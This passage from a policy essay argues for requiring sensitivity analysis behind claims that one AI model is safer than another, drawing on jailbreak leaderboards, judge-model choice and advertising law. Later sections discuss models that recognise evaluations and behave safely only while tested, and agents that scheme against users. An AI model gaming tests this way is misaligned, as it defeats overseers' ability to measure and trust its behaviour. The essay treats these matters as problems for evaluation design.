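- the threat it covers and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the test environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- scores weighted by the severity of the harm
- the variation between repeated runs, with confidence intervals
- how the designers checked any AI judge
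- how closely the scores track general capability

A paper that catalogued 45 benchmarks and related tools also calls for mandatory analysis of how sensitive results are to prompt wording. Current practice falls well short of this. Of the 45, 26 lacked a basic figure such as the number of tasks.

The checklist from McCaslin and colleagues is for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and some of them work for METR and SecureBio, which run such tests. The items to report include which safeguards were active, results under alternative test conditions, and the findings that would falsify the developer's conclusion. The last item is similar to a break-even point, but it concerns one model's risk rather than which of two models is riskier. The checklist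 also grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test.

Timm and colleagues set a minimum standard for safeguards. A model meets it if none of a defined set of widely available jailbreaks can reliably get the model to give harmful help. The standard does not cover how developers should report comparisons, though the leaderboard's report includes a sensitivity analysis to check whether the ranking holds.

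| Proposal | Publish assumptions | Vary them | Report reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Yes | Not required, but correct for judge errors | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Repeated runs and reworded prompts | No |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Yes | Alternative test conditions | Only what would falsify a conclusion about one model |
| Zhang | The judge and its exact instructions | Several wordings of the instructions | No, only the range of scores |
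| Timm and colleagues' minimum standard | No | No | No |

The range Zhang suggests would improve on a single score, but a claimant would also have to report the ranking under each wording.

### What existing law covers

Advertising law already applies to some of these claims. The US Federal Trade Commission expects a reasonable basis for claims about AI, as it does for environmental ones, and competitors can sue over false advertising. In December 2024 the commission took action against IntelliVision, alleging that the company lacked evidence for its claims that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias and was among the most accurate on the market. The settlement requires the company to support such claims with competent and reliable testing. EU law requires comparative advertising to objectively compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative.

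California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so a misleading claim about resistance to phishing would usually fall outside it. A law requiring audits would not necessarily help either, because an auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety policy does not learn whether the developer's model is safer than a rival's.

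These laws mostly deal with claims that are false or lack evidence. A developer that tests two models with one judge and truthfully reports the result has evidence, even if another judge would reverse the order. A regulator could call the omission misleading, as the British advertising authority did when Ryanair left out seating density, but usually only after people had seen the claim. Advertising law also has little power over rankings by academics, nonprofits and government agencies.

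### The case for a duty

Usually only those making a comparison can test the assumptions behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the published work they reviewed often defined attack success rates ambiguously, and that the released code often left out the calculation. They warn that most faulty comparisons can't be fixed afterwards unless the evaluators logged their data in great detail. If evaluators knew in advance that they would have to vary the judge or the number of attempts, they would have a reason to keep every response and verdict.

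Developers also have a commercial interest in the result. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies testing models under severe time pressure, and note that some have made new models look more capable by comparing them with competitors' outdated scores. They expect the same could happen with safety. They also cite the drug company Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for years. That example is less relevant, because a company willing to hide data could also hide a sensitivity analysis. A requirement would do more to correct honest developers who had never checked whether their ranking held.

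Some assumptions with large effects are easy to overlook. Li and colleagues cite evidence that refusal rates shift by 30% to 70% once a model works with more than 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel. A ranking based on short prompts may not hold for a law firm that gives a model hundreds of pages at a time.

The life-cycle cases suggest that merely requiring a sensitivity analysis would achieve little. Ramboll's study of take-away packaging included one, but the range it tested ended just short of a critic's estimate of the break-even point. A requirement to look for the point where the comparison reverses would have obliged Ramboll to test beyond that range.

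### No agreed functional unit

Life-cycle analysts can compare cups by the serving, but AI evaluators have no equivalent unit for safety. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, 24 measure safety without measuring how much useful work the agent does, and only two give more weight to more severe failures. Without such weights, an unnecessary notification counts the same as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

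The choice of unit can change the result. Suppose that, for every 100 tasks attempted, model A causes two harmful incidents and completes 40 tasks, while model B causes four incidents and completes 80. A causes half as many incidents per task attempted, but the models tie at five incidents per 100 tasks completed. Counting incidents per completed task suits a business that will keep trying until the work is done, while counting them per attempt suits one that gives up after a single failure. Li and colleagues recommend comparing safety at equal usefulness, which would prevent a model from ranking well merely because it does little.

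Life-cycle analysts have a similar problem with impact categories, which is why ISO 14044 requires a separate comparison in each. Anyone claiming that one AI model is safer than another could likewise name the risk, the task and the kind of user. Others can test the claim that a model is "harder to hijack through email than model B". An unqualified claim that it is "safer" would need support for every major risk, which few developers could provide. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against broad claims than against requiring sensitivity analysis.

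### Models that change within weeks

A safety comparison can become outdated within weeks. Timm and colleagues tested the latest models from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. By the week of 13 July, three of the four companies had released newer models, and the team had to test again.

The broad ranking stayed the same after these releases. Neither the old nor the new Claude and GPT models yielded a universal jailbreak, while both versions of Grok yielded many. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that an expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as before in each of the other four domains. A company that advertised an advantage over Grok in biology would have had to withdraw the claim.

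A sensitivity analysis requirement could accommodate frequent model releases if every claim named the exact versions compared and lapsed when the developer replaced either one. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers also disclose whether they tested the released version and, if not, estimate how much more capable it is than the one they tested. Frequent releases are a more serious problem for outside review, because a panel that takes months would approve claims about models that nobody uses any more. Reviewers could instead approve the test procedure once and let the claimant rerun it for each release, with occasional checks.

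### The cost of testing

Varying many assumptions together quickly becomes expensive. Five assumptions with three values each give 243 combinations, and each one may require thousands of responses.

Some variations take much less computation than others. Zhang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 2,400 responses from six models and reused them for all 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, which required about 28,800 verdicts. Changing the scoring rule or the threshold for success takes even less computation, because the evaluator only has to recalculate the results. New prompts, new attacks and long agent tasks take the most, because the models have to run again.

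Screening can reduce the amount of testing. Trying the leaderboard's 1,500 jailbreaks on 360 requests with four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Timm and colleagues first tried each jailbreak on 40 requests per model, a ninth of the full set, and continued only with those that worked on at least half of the requests in a domain. A claimant could similarly test each assumption on a small sample, then run full tests on those that narrow the gap. This might miss assumptions that matter only in combination, so the full tests should also change some assumptions together.

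Requiring the same sensitivity analysis from everyone would burden small independent testers most, and their work is a useful check on developers. A fairer rule would require anyone who claims that one model is safer than another to rescore existing responses, but require new runs only from those with a commercial interest in the result. Anyone who could not afford the analysis could still publish scores without making such a claim.

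### Details that could help attackers

Publishing prompts and successful attacks could help people misuse a model or help developers train their models to pass the test. Both concerns are reasonable, but most of what a required sensitivity analysis would disclose is less risky to publish. For example, readers can learn that one model did better under 11 of 12 judges without seeing any harmful responses.

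Disclosing where a reversal occurs can help attackers more. If a claimant reports that its model loses its lead when requests are in a particular code, attackers learn to try that code. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which applies their checklist to three developers' reports, notes that several companies already share many details with such outside organisations. Timm and colleagues published a redacted report, sent the full version to the developers in advance, and offer it on request to governments, AI institutes and established security researchers.

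Confidential review has the drawback that readers must trust the reviewer, as they had to with the restaurant data in Ramboll's study. The public version should therefore at least name the type of change that reverses the order, such as "encoded requests", unless the outside body agrees that even naming it would be dangerous.

### Who chooses the ranges

If whoever makes a comparison also chooses which values to test, they can stop before the ranking reverses. For numerical assumptions, this problem is partly solved by requiring them to report the break-even point, which is the value at which the ranking reverses. They would have to keep testing until they reached that point or the values became impossible, so their choice of range would no longer determine the result. For example, a developer would report that its model leads up to 40 attempts, rather than that it leads at one and at ten.

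This does not work for choices such as the judge, which have no natural scale. A claimant could pick three judges that happen to agree, or three that do not distinguish between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a judge that looked for fixed phrases gave every model an attack success rate of zero, while another judge gave rates as high as 43% for the same jailbreak, even on GPT models. Adding the first judge to a sensitivity analysis could never reverse a ranking, because it gives all the models the same score.

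For choices of this kind, someone other than the claimant should set the list. It could include several judges with known error rates and at least five paraphrases of each test case, the minimum Li and colleagues recommend for future robustness benchmarks. Competitors could propose additions, as they can when they join a critical review panel in life-cycle assessment. Claimants should record their choices before they see the results.

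### Manufactured doubt

A company with an unsafe model could use a sensitivity analysis requirement to make a real difference in safety look uncertain. With enough judges, prompts and settings to choose from, it will probably find one under which its model looks safer than a competitor's. The tobacco industry similarly spent decades funding research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking.

Zhang's results suggest that this problem is limited when the variations are reasonable. Across the 12 wordings, 11 of the 15 pairs of models kept the same order, two tied under one wording, and two reversed. A developer with a model in one of the four pairs that tied or reversed could fairly dispute its position, but DeepSeek could not.

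To prevent misuse, a report should describe how unusual the conditions for a reversal are. A reversal under two of 12 equally reasonable wordings weakens a claim, but a reversal that occurs only with a judge known to miss most harmful responses does not. A rival might still quote the reversal without the explanation, much as newspapers quoted 20,000 uses for an organic cotton bag without mentioning that the figure was based on ozone depletion. Misleading advertising law would apply to the rival's claims too.

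### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Li and colleagues include this among the risks of AI agents, in the form of an agent that behaves safely during evaluation while pursuing other aims after release. Suppose that a model would give harmful responses to a share u of requests in ordinary use. In a test, it recognises a share d of the prompts, whatever their content, and always responds safely to those. The measured rate is

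a = (1 − d)u.

A test measures how often a model behaves unsafely during the test, but not its true rate of unsafe behaviour or the share of prompts it recognises as tests. A measured rate of 4% could come from a model that has a true rate of 4% and recognises no tests, or from one that has a true rate of 20% but recognises 80% of the prompts and behaves safely on those. Compared with a rival that never recognises tests and has a rate of 10%, the first model is safer, while the second behaves unsafely twice as often despite having the same score as the first.

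Changing the judge, the number of prompts or the attack budget does not separate these cases if the model still recognises the test. More realistic prompts can provide some evidence. If the harmful-response rate rises with more realistic prompts, recognition is one possible explanation. If the rate stays the same, the model may have recognised both sets of prompts or neither. Closer oversight also may not make models behave better. Li and colleagues cite a study of agents that scheme against their users' wishes, in which more oversight sometimes raised the rate of scheming by up to 25%.

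A claimant can still report a break-even point for this assumption. If the rival's measured rate is b and the rival never recognises tests, the first model's lead disappears when

d = 1 − a/b.

In CAISI's jailbreak comparison, the rates were 8% for the American models and 94% for DeepSeek. The American models would have had to recognise 91% of the prompts for their true rate to equal DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet's narrow lead over GLM-5 under the first of Zhang's wordings would disappear if Sonnet had recognised 27% of the prompts. Nobody knows the true values of d, but the first ranking depends on them less than the second.

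McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel cars as a warning. The cars' software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted, which researchers discovered by measuring emissions on the road. The AI equivalent of those road measurements is evidence from actual use, such as incident reports or samples of real conversations. Developers hold this evidence and have privacy reasons not to publish it. Such evidence is scarce. Only one of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined runs in a live environment, and they found none whose results had been validated against incidents in real use.

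### Three ways to design the duty

A legal duty on all public claims would have the widest reach, but it might lead developers to replace testable claims with vague ones, such as "our most responsible model". In the United States, courts protect research and journalism more strongly than advertising, so such a law could probably regulate developers' marketing but not academic papers or independent leaderboards.

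A narrower rule could require sensitivity analysis only where a comparison gives the developer a legal benefit, as the EU's "similarly safe or safer" label does. The case for requiring it is clearest here, because the comparison replaces outside testing. The AI Office could require developers to include the analysis in the justification they already send. Few claims would be affected, and a developer that objected could have the full assessment done instead. The rule would not cover advertising or government rankings, and the public might never see the results.

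The third design is a voluntary standard with outside review. Like ISO 14044, it would depend on companies wanting to say they follow it. Developers with robust rankings would have a reason to follow it, but those with fragile rankings could ignore it.

The second design is the best place to start, alongside a voluntary standard for other claims. A general legal duty would be premature because evaluators have not yet agreed on which assumptions to vary. Zhang also cautions that nobody has shown whether reporting several judge wordings makes benchmarks more useful. A voluntary standard could provide that evidence before a legislature made the practice compulsory.

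### What a compliant claim would state

The leaderboard's comparison of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already contains most of what a sensitivity analysis requirement would call for. The table rearranges the information Timm and colleagues published and marks what is missing.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro resists fixed jailbreaks better than Grok 4.5 |
| Basis of comparison | 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, counting those that work on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains |
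| Result | 18 such jailbreaks for Gemini, 63 for Grok |
| Dates and settings | Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026, Grok in the week of 13 July; both on high reasoning; response limits of 8,192 tokens for Gemini and 30,000 for Grok |
| Judge | GPT-5.4-mini, which missed 24.7% of harmful responses from Gemini and 23.0% from Grok 4.3; no figure for Grok 4.5 |
| Assumptions varied | Random or expert-chosen jailbreaks, the screening rule, the 75% threshold and the size of the full test |
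| Reversals | None found, but the models tie in biology |
| Assumptions not varied | The judge model, attacks that adapt to responses, and use as an agent |
| Test recognition | Not measured |
| Expiry | When either company replaces its model |

Readers would want the different response limits explained because a shorter limit could make Gemini look safer by cutting off harmful responses before the judge saw them. Timm and colleagues found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases, too few to explain the gap.

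Because space is limited, an advertisement could give just the result, the main exception and a link to the rest: "In July 2026 tests, random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5. The models tied in biology, and the tests did not include adaptive attacks." Under the same rules, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could use the leaderboard to claim that its model was the safer of the two.
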